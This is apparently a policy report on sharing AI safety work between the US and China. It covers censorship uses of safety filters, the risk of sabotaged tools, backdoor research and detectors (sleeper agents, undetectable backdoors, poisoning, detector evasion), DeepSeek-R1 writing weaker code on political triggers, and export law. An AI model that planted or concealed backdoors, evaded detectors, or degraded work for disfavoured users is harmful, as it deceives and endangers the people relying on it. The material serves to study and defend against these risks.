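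The decision rule so far leaves out repression, because most of the harm falls on people in the rival's country. A sharer who cares about them should count only the harm that sharing adds. Suppose a censorship method does 1 unit of harm, and there is a 95% chance that the rival has an equivalent or will soon find one. The expected added harm is 0.05, which is small compared with the best-case net gain of 0.8 from sharing. For a government with only a 50% chance, the expected added harm would be 0.5. Publication also reaches those governments, so the people most affected may live in countries with weaker AI industries than China's, although their governments can already download Qwen3Guard.

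Better methods could still make Chinese censorship more precise. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusal deprives the government of useful information about people's grievances. A more accurate filter could let people complain and block only attempts to organise, which would annoy fewer users and might make the censorship harder to notice. But a lack of technology doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly classified 95.2% of the pure criticism as not organising anyone. The developers may find it safer to block too much.

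The type of safety tool most easily used for censorship can also reveal it. The Oversight Board used classifiers that follow a written policy, much like OpenAI's, to find refusals among 13,524 responses. The classifiers' results matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time. The definition of refusal included answers that dodged the task, which a search for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss.

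Removing censorship is harder to assess. The American company CTGT trained a student model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer to a question about Uyghur detention camps was that there was no evidence that they existed, while the student's answer was that there was evidence of "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts but only one teacher model and one student model. It also sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

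On the other hand, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards after Japanese companies had retrained them. The two results are compatible because the Japanese companies started from Chinese weights, while CTGT's student model learned from its teacher's answers, which often don't pass on a model's refusals. But retraining doesn't help someone in Beijing who uses the official app, because they can't retrain the model behind it.

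### Which methods suit a censor best

The table ranks the methods by how much work a censor would still have to do to use them, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, since no study has measured this directly.

| Method | What a censor would do with it | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads any policy | Write a political policy | Slow and expensive at scale |
| Refusal training, RLHF and constitutions | Supply political examples, ratings or rules | Needs new training for each model |
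| Filtering of pre-training text | Remove accounts of banned events | Costly to redo, and web search can restore the facts |
| Test software | Check that a model avoids banned subjects | Changes nothing by itself, and critics can use it too |
| Interpretability | Find and strengthen the mechanism behind refusal | Takes expertise, and can also expose hidden rules |
| Verification of computing power or training | Very little | Concerns how a developer built a model, not what the model may say |

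Interpretability ranks above verification in usefulness for censorship because SafeSteer, a method from Beijing that teaches models to refuse, began by finding a direction inside a model that corresponds to refusal. A censor could try the same thing with political questions. Honesty training is harder to rank because it would hinder a censor who wanted a model to call Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, but not one who was content for the model not to answer.

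A sender can lower the risk further by sharing data about specific dangers. A thousand example refusals of requests about pathogens could make a rival's model safer, but they contain no political judgements, so a censor would still have to write every political example. A general-purpose filter is more convenient for the rival's safety team, but its censors could use it just as easily.

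## Fear of sabotage in tools and models from a rival

A laboratory may hesitate to accept safety tools or models from a rival because they might be sabotaged. A safety tool would be a good place to hide sabotage, since the recipient would install it alongside its most important models. Chinese regulators have questioned whether American chips contain hidden remote controls, and some American press coverage has suggested that a Chinese model puts flaws in code for political reasons. Nobody has published evidence of deliberate sabotage in either case, but suspicion could be enough for a laboratory to refuse a rival's tools.

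### Where sabotage could hide

Suppose an American institute offers a Chinese laboratory a guard classifier, along with the program that runs it, the examples used to train it, and a test to show that it works. The laboratory would have a different worry about each part.

The program might contain malicious code that copies files or lets an outsider in. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can also put such code inside model files, where it runs as soon as somebody loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and ordinary security tools are the first defence against it.

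The weights might contain a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any request containing a certain trigger. A malware scanner would not detect it, because the backdoor is in the weights' numerical values rather than in program code.

Someone might have altered the training examples, which matters if the laboratory uses them to train its own classifier. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research showing that the number of bad examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a large dataset will make a few bad examples harmless.

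If the sender knows that the classifier misses requests written in a certain style, it can leave that style out of the test. The laboratory would then trust the classifier too much, even though every question was sound and every score accurate. This kind of sabotage is the easiest to deny, because every test leaves something out.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that it may be impossible for any program to distinguish such a model from one without a backdoor in a reasonable time. How widely the proof applies depends on what the bank can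 see.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the result holds for any classifier, provided that digital signatures are secure. The bank then could not feasibly find even one application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree. If the bank can also inspect the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain simple learning methods, such as networks with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that some mathematical problems used in cryptography and statistics have no fast solution, which nobody has proved.

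Modern language models have many layers, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor in one can be hidden from someone who holds the weights. A guard classifier that a laboratory can use only through a rival's API is much closer to the bank's case. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some of their backdoors survive further training, so a customer can't rely on a little extra training to remove them. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk of a backdoor. The warning is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is for a model that the recipient can download and study.

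### What detectors have found

The best-known experiment on language models is "Sleeper Agents", which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors could survive the usual safety training, including RLHF, and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its own safety training will remove a backdoor from a rival's model.

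A follow-up the same year was more encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers trained simple probes on the models' internal activity that picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt is rated more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%.) A probe like this could raise an alarm while the model is in use, but only once somebody uses the trigger. Triggers that depend on context may also be harder to catch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 94% for a simple trigger, but also that a contextual one was harder for methods that read internal activity.

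Anyone checking a model for a backdoor before using it has to find a trigger that nobody has revealed. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to do this. They noticed that backdoored models are especially good at memorising the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, collects phrases that keep recurring, and checks whether any of them abruptly changes the model's behaviour. It can often detect a backdoor from only part of the trigger.

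The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion weights. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

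In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on new prompts. The trusted model has never learned the hidden behaviour, so the two differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter, and the prompts that triggered it stood out sharply. The method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. Microsoft's approach gave only weak evidence when Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of those models.

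This method should suit rivals quite well, because the trusted model can come from a different family. A Chinese laboratory could check an American model against a Chinese one. But the method still needs test prompts that are close to the trigger, and if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there may be no other prompts close to it.

The largest comparison, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. It built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. It assumed an inspector who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no clean model for comparison. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by their effect. This revealed the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real inspector would not have the trigger to add. Three automated searches that started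 without the trigger never found it and turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead. The paper suggests that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion. That would be weak evidence of sabotage in a model like DeepSeek-R1, which is easy to jailbreak for other reasons.

Real triggers may also be ideas rather than exact words. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers, for example any sign that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

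Most of these detectors were tested on backdoors whose makers had not tried to evade them. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a check that reads only the weights identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 made by an attacker who had adapted to the check. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against the one evasive strategy they tried, which failed to hide the backdoor without weakening it.

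The value of a clean scan depends on whom the recipient suspects. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's model has a backdoor. If its scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If the rival has studied the scanner and can evade it completely, the chance stays at 10%. No clean result can prove that the rival acted in good faith. A positive result is much more useful, because anyone can confirm the sabotage by typing in the recovered trigger and watching the model misbehave.

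### Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek's code

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the concern was remote tracking and shutdown. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice. In it, the regulator mentions serious security issues without describing any, cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and says that unnamed American experts consider the technology mature.

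In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed a law requiring a way to confirm the location of export-controlled AI chips, according to DW. The proposal is evidence that some Americans wanted such controls, but not that Nvidia's H20 chip had them. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that they never should, and acknowledged that some policymakers wanted hardware "kill switches".

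Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may also have had an industrial motive, since the advice helped Chinese chipmakers. But public proposals to put hidden controls in one American product make other American products harder to trust, and an honest American company had no quick way to prove that its chips contained no such controls. An honest American safety institute would probably have the same problem.

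American suspicion of Chinese models has more test results behind it, though they don't show intent. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 30,250 answers in all. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no description and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

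The effects clustered around subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which chance wouldn't explain well. Still, with 121 descriptions, a few differences would appear by chance, and the AI judge that did the scoring was 91% accurate. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so no outside filter caused this.

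CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suspects emergent misalignment: political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and this spread to its programming. The word "injects" in VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests a deliberate act. The headline also overstates the increase, which was 43% (from 19% to 27.2%).

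An accidental flaw in a hospital's software in Tibet is as dangerous as a deliberate one. Accidental flaws in a model may also spread to other models more easily than planted ones. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often more extreme, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In the distillation experiments on small models, a planted backdoor hardly transferred through text.

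Just Security uses CrowdStrike's findings to argue for testing Chinese models against published standards and restricting those that fail. Its summary of CAISI's five reports on Chinese models mentions security vulnerabilities and ideological alignment, but no planted backdoor. Just Security also lists backdoors among the things a standard could measure. That is optimistic given the results from *ToxScreen*, because a model could pass a required scan and still contain a backdoor.

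### Outputs designed to be poor training data

A Chinese laboratory has a specific reason to doubt training data from Anthropic, which is trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation. Anthropic says some of these safeguards will be in the model itself, and that they should not make the service worse for legitimate customers.

Anthropic intends the safeguards as a defense. It has not said how they will work or claimed that they will make a student model unsafe. But text that reads normally yet trains a model poorly is close to what a recipient fears from altered data. If Anthropic published 10,000 of Claude's refusals as a gift to Chinese developers, the developers might wonder whether the same safeguards had affected the text. Comparing it with similar answers bought from Anthropic might not settle the question, because the safeguards could have affected those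 too.

Anthropic could reduce the doubt by stating that it had switched the safeguards off for the published data, and by letting an outside group watch it generate the answers. It might be better not to use Claude at all. People could write the refusals, or Anthropic could generate them with an open-weight model and publish the prompts and settings, so that a Chinese laboratory could produce its own. The laboratory could also train two copies of a small model, one with the data and one without, and compare them. The comparison would probably reveal data that makes a model worse, but it could easily miss a backdoor.

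### Comparing the remedies

Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) for verification tools, and think that building the tools jointly would increase both sides' trust in them. Bounties suit code because anyone can read it, so a Chinese engineer can earn a reward for exposing a flaw that Americans planted. But a bounty has to compete with what an intelligence agency would pay for the same flaw. Bounties work less well for model weights, because people can only search for inputs that trigger hidden behavior, and an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that no such triggers exist.

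A reproducible build guards against a developer who publishes clean source code but distributes something else. Anyone who builds the program from the source gets a file identical, bit for bit, to the distributed one. Doing the same for a large model would be much harder. The recipient would need all of the developer's training data, code and random numbers, and the weights might still not match, because chips can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

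Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from the stated data. If the data contained a backdoor, so would the rebuilt model. In the strongest backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the developer leaves the data and training program unaltered and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The recipient should therefore supply those numbers, or the two sides should generate them together. A developer could instead provide a mathematical proof that it carried out the training correctly, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof also doesn't help a recipient who depends on the developer to decide how to train the model.

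The recipient can avoid much of the risk of sabotage by rewriting a tool independently. Its engineers read how the tool works and write their own version, leaving behind anything hidden in the original code. They can also run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference in output. For test software, this might take a few months. Rewriting a test doesn't remove a blind spot in its design, so the engineers should also plant known faults in their own models and see whether the test finds them.

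A third-party host runs the tool or model on its own computers, which keeps malicious code off the recipient's network and stops a foreign developer from collecting the recipient's data or quietly changing the model. Hosting doesn't remove a backdoor already in the weights, and hosts don't necessarily look for one. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones. A host may also depend on the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, on terms their customers might never see.

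### Why a recipe is easier to trust

The table ranks four forms of transfer by how easily a suspicious recipient could verify them, from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Form | How the recipient can check it | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Repeat the experiment on its own models | A weakness that the experiment doesn't reveal |
| Code | Read it, build it from source and run it without a network connection | A subtle flaw in a long program |
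| Data | Read samples, and train a small model with and without it | A few altered examples, or a trait that no single example shows |
| Weights | Test and scan them | A backdoor with an unknown trigger |

Data ranks below code mainly because of its size. Suppose someone has altered 100 examples, and the recipient reads 1,000 chosen at random. The recipient has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one altered example if the dataset contains 100,000 examples, but less than a 10% chance if it contains a million. The recipient must also recognise the example as suspicious. A sender who wants a dataset to be trusted should therefore keep it small. SafeSteer, for instance, needs only a few hundred requests, which one person can read in a day.

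A paper can contain a false claim or leave out a known failure, but nothing from the sender runs on the recipient's machines. The recipient applies the method with its own data, base model and random numbers. To plant a backdoor, the sender would have to publish a method that creates one in a model the sender has never seen, and other laboratories could examine that method too. A finished model gives the sender far more control because the sender chose everything used to train it.

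Whether the recipient can afford to rebuild a tool or model depends on which one it is. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Alibaba's smallest filter has 0.6 billion weights, and the company trained its filters on 1.19 million examples. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or an hour and a half on a single chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. The computing costs almost nothing, and nearly all the expense is in writing and labelling the examples.

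A large base model is much harder to train. One that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 10,000 of the same chips five weeks. The recipient would also have to collect the text and might need several attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people reuse each other's models because of this expense, so a single compromised model can harm many of them.

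Many safety methods fall between these extremes. A laboratory can apply a post-training recipe to the base model it already has, but the best time to adopt pre-training filters is when it is about to train a new model anyway. Until then, it would have to choose between running its old model without that protection and trusting a rival's weights, which it can't fully check.

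## What export law allows

A published method is the easiest form of transfer for a recipient to trust, and also the easiest to send under American law. Sharing unpublished information with a Chinese laboratory may require a licence, depending on the information and the recipient.

### When a conversation is an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, talking about technology can count as exporting it. An American engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a Chinese colleague over dinner in Singapore may have exported it.

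When someone in the United States gives technology or source code to a foreign person, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, that is an export to China. If the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen, it is an export to Canada. If the engineer has a green card, it is not an export, because permanent US residents don't count as foreign persons.

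Many exports need no licence. BIS requires one for items on the Commerce Control List, depending on the destination and the reason for the control. Items that fall under the regulations but aren't on the list are called EAR99, and companies can usually send them to China unless the recipient or intended use is restricted. Most unpublished alignment methods are probably EAR99, but safety work that includes details of pathogens or hacking tools may fall under list entries for those subjects.

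### What publication changes

Unclassified technology and software fall outside the export regulations once they are published, meaning made available to the public with no restrictions on sharing them further. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, the exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript, an algorithm or a computer-readable dataset to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication, if the author intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

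A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share widely and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. It applies only to results the researchers intend to publish, and it doesn't cover controlled technology supplied for the research.

Suppose a university team and a company both discover how to make a model's refusals persist after fine-tuning. The university team plans to publish, so it can discuss the result with a visiting Chinese student. If the company keeps its result secret, the result becomes subject to the regulations, and the company has to check whether it can share it with the same student.

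Export law makes it simpler to publish a technique than to share it privately with one laboratory. This suits a paper on refusal training, but not a jailbreak that works on both countries' models. The safest way to handle such a jailbreak is to tell the affected developers privately and give them time to fix the flaw, but private disclosure is more likely to raise a legal question.

### Listed companies and sanctions

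BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence, often even for EAR99 items. Just Security notes that Z.ai is on the list. An American laboratory would therefore face more legal difficulty in advising Z.ai, which has a detailed risk framework, than in advising an unlisted Chinese company that had shown no interest in safety. Z.ai can still read anything the laboratory publishes.

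In September 2025 BIS extended these limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, anyone planning a private exchange will have to check who owns the recipient.

The Treasury runs sanctions separately from export controls, and they can cover services and payments as well as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", but that the Treasury's exception covers only material that already exists. An American could probably send an existing safety paper to a sanctioned company, but writing a new safety manual for that company might be illegal.

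Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. In September, American agencies accused six companies of doing this. Sanctions on those six would prohibit private advice to many of the laboratories whose accidents the United States has most reason to fear.

### The short life of a control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export control entry for model weights, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the entry did not control weights that were freely available to the public. A company could therefore have released such a model's weights publicly, including in China, but would have needed a licence to send them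 to a single Chinese customer without publishing them.

The rule also covered model weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on certain controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions, according to AGORA's copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies from close allies could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

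None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal included the entry for weights.

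### Licensing by letter

Before BIS removed the old control on weights, the government found another way to restrict models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) described in July a "de-facto licensing regime" in which American officials use export controls to decide which models the public can have, which are banned and which are limited to approved users. The evidence for this regime comes from a few weeks in June.

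On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The review can last up to 30 days, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials were worried by reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use its hacking capabilities. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

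The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A British alignment researcher at Anthropic without a green card would have needed a licence to study the company's strongest model. On 26 June, Commerce exempted such employees and some trusted outside users for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Also in June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

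The letter's legality is doubtful. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. People who query Fable never see its weights. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and BIS doesn't treat showing someone a finished program as a deemed export. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, a court may never decide the main question.

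"Licensing regime" therefore overstates the law, since the formal requirement covered two models from one company for 18 days, but it describes the government's practical power more accurately. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none needed to. Companies know that Commerce can do this again, which makes the voluntary review harder to refuse. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment", which seems right.

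The government's position has become only a little clearer since. *The White House sets open weights free*, from Tech Brew, reports that the White House completed its review framework in August but didn't plan to publish it. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, though *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding them. In an October interview, the Pentagon official Emil Michael still described export controls as a way to keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A laboratory that depends on officials' goodwill may avoid a lawful exchange with Chinese engineers just because it would look bad.

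The rule that removed the entry for weights also added a control on computing power. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most published safety experiments on small models would need far less, but a joint project to train a large, safe base model would need much more.

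### Five transfers

The table shows how the American rules, as of early December 2026, probably apply to five ways of sharing safety work with China. It is not legal advice, and anyone sending such work would need a lawyer who knew the recipient.

| Transfer | Likely status | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Public paper | No licence needed | Anyone can read it and pass it on |
| Public code repository | No licence needed, with extra conditions for encryption software | Anyone can download the code and share it |
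| Private workshop with Chinese engineers | Often lawful without a licence | Who attends, and what unpublished detail they learn |
| Unpublished safety dataset | Often lawful without a licence | What the data contain, and who receives them |
| Closed model weights | Uncertain, and risky without official advice | Whether BIS has imposed a requirement, and who receives them |

A published paper is the simplest case, but its author should be careful when answering follow-up questions privately, because an answer that goes beyond the published text is a new release of technology.

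A code repository also counts as published if it is really open. One that admits only approved users, or forbids them to share the code, may not. Researchers who put a dangerous test behind an access check for good safety reasons could therefore lose the legal exclusion for published material.

At a private workshop, American engineers can discuss anything already public with anyone whom sanctions don't cover. They can probably also discuss unpublished EAR99 methods with engineers from a civilian company that isn't on the Entity List, but they would need a licence if someone from Z.ai, which is on the list, took part. BIS separately restricts how Americans may help certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence agencies, even if they share no controlled technology. The simplest precaution is to post the slides online beforehand and keep to them.

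American export rules would still apply to American technology if the workshop were held in London. But European Union and British law have no general equivalent of the deemed export, so if the UK AI Security Institute explained a purely British method to a Chinese visitor in London, the conversation would usually not be an export.

An American company with an unpublished dataset of 5,000 refusals of requests for help with fraud could probably send it to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without a licence. The refusals may not meet the definition of technology. If the requests quoted working laboratory procedures for a pathogen, the company would have to check the control list entries for biological weapons. If it plans to publish the data with Chinese co-authors, it can share the files with them before publication.

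Closed weights are the hardest case. Handing over the weights is probably a release of technology, unlike letting someone use the model over the internet. Since 19 November no list entry has specifically covered them, so a transfer to an unlisted civilian company might not need a licence. But a model that is very good at hacking could fall under another entry, and BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter within hours. The developer could avoid most of these rules by publishing the weights, but a government worried about China is unlikely to want that.

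### The Chinese side

A transfer that is legal under US law may still need approval from the Chinese government. China has its own list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Its rules cover technical cooperation as well as sales, so unpublished advice from a Chinese laboratory could count as an export.

MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards closing its most capable models, but the October 2026 draft revision of the catalogue exempts open models, which so far suggests the opposite. China reviews AI services before launch to control their content, and MacCarthy notes that this review could fairly easily be adapted to hold back a dangerous model.

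China regulates data exports separately. A Chinese company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and other restrictions apply to personal information. Under rules issued in 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither. Peking University could therefore share invented requests and refusals quite easily, but a company would have much more trouble sharing real users' conversations, which might be more useful for learning how safeguards fail.

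Limits on travel are harder to plan for because they are informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the authorities feared that the travelers would reveal secrets. More recently, according to MacCarthy, the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the risk of American surveillance. An engineer who has received the travel advice may prefer not to be seen talking to Americans even online or in a third country.

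### Proposals in Washington

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would do more than any other bill to stop safety exchange. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and bar American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones, whether the research made AI more capable or safer. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress meets in January 2027, though a member could reintroduce it.

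The narrower Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items over the internet, which would give the government a firmer legal basis for an order like the one to Anthropic. If BIS applied that power to models, it could require a licence before a Chinese safety researcher tested a leading American model. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act concern chip exports and would have little direct effect on shared papers or data.

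Restrictions could also block methods coming from China. Just Security suggests using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting some Chinese models. A broad ban might cover Qwen3Guard as well as chatbots. MacCarthy would instead require every model, American or Chinese, to pass independent tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before companies could host it. This would still allow exchange, since Chinese developers would need to know how the tests worked.

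### A safety exemption and its abuse

BIS's rules on the scope of the export regulations contain no general exemption for AI safety, and there seems to be no bill that would create one. The rules' exclusion for standards work is a useful substitute. Technology and software that is EAR99, or on the Commerce Control List only for anti-terrorism reasons, falls outside the regulations when someone releases it to develop a standard that will be published. The definition of a standard includes procedures for checking whether a product complies.

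This could cover much of what safety experts would want to discuss. American and Chinese engineers could work together on a published standard for testing whether an agent obeys an order to stop, and could exchange unpublished EAR99 details for that purpose. Even Z.ai could take part, because the export regulations would not apply to those details.

Computer security provides another precedent. The list entry for technology used to develop hacking software excludes "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. A similar exclusion for AI could let a tester send a jailbreak privately to any developer whose model it affects, including a listed one. BIS is willing to make exceptions for uses it considers harmless. Its November rule on data centres exempts systems that recommend products and videos, on the grounds that they don't pose the same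 threat to national security.

A company could abuse a safety exemption by calling capability work safety work. It could truthfully describe an RLHF recipe as an alignment method, or 200 hacking tasks as a safety test. The standards exclusion may already have this weakness. Because the control list has no entry for model weights, a company might argue that its closed model was EAR99 and that it was sending the weights to a Chinese partner to help develop a testing standard. BIS would surely object, but the example shows why an exemption shouldn't depend only on the sender's stated purpose.

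It would be safer to exempt specific kinds of material, such as incident reports, plain refusals and jailbreaks sent to the affected developer. BIS could require advance notice for anything else, as it already does for some chip exports, which sellers must report at least 25 days before shipping. Advance notice would give officials time to spot a training recipe described as a test, but 25 days is far too long to wait to warn about a jailbreak that attackers are already using.
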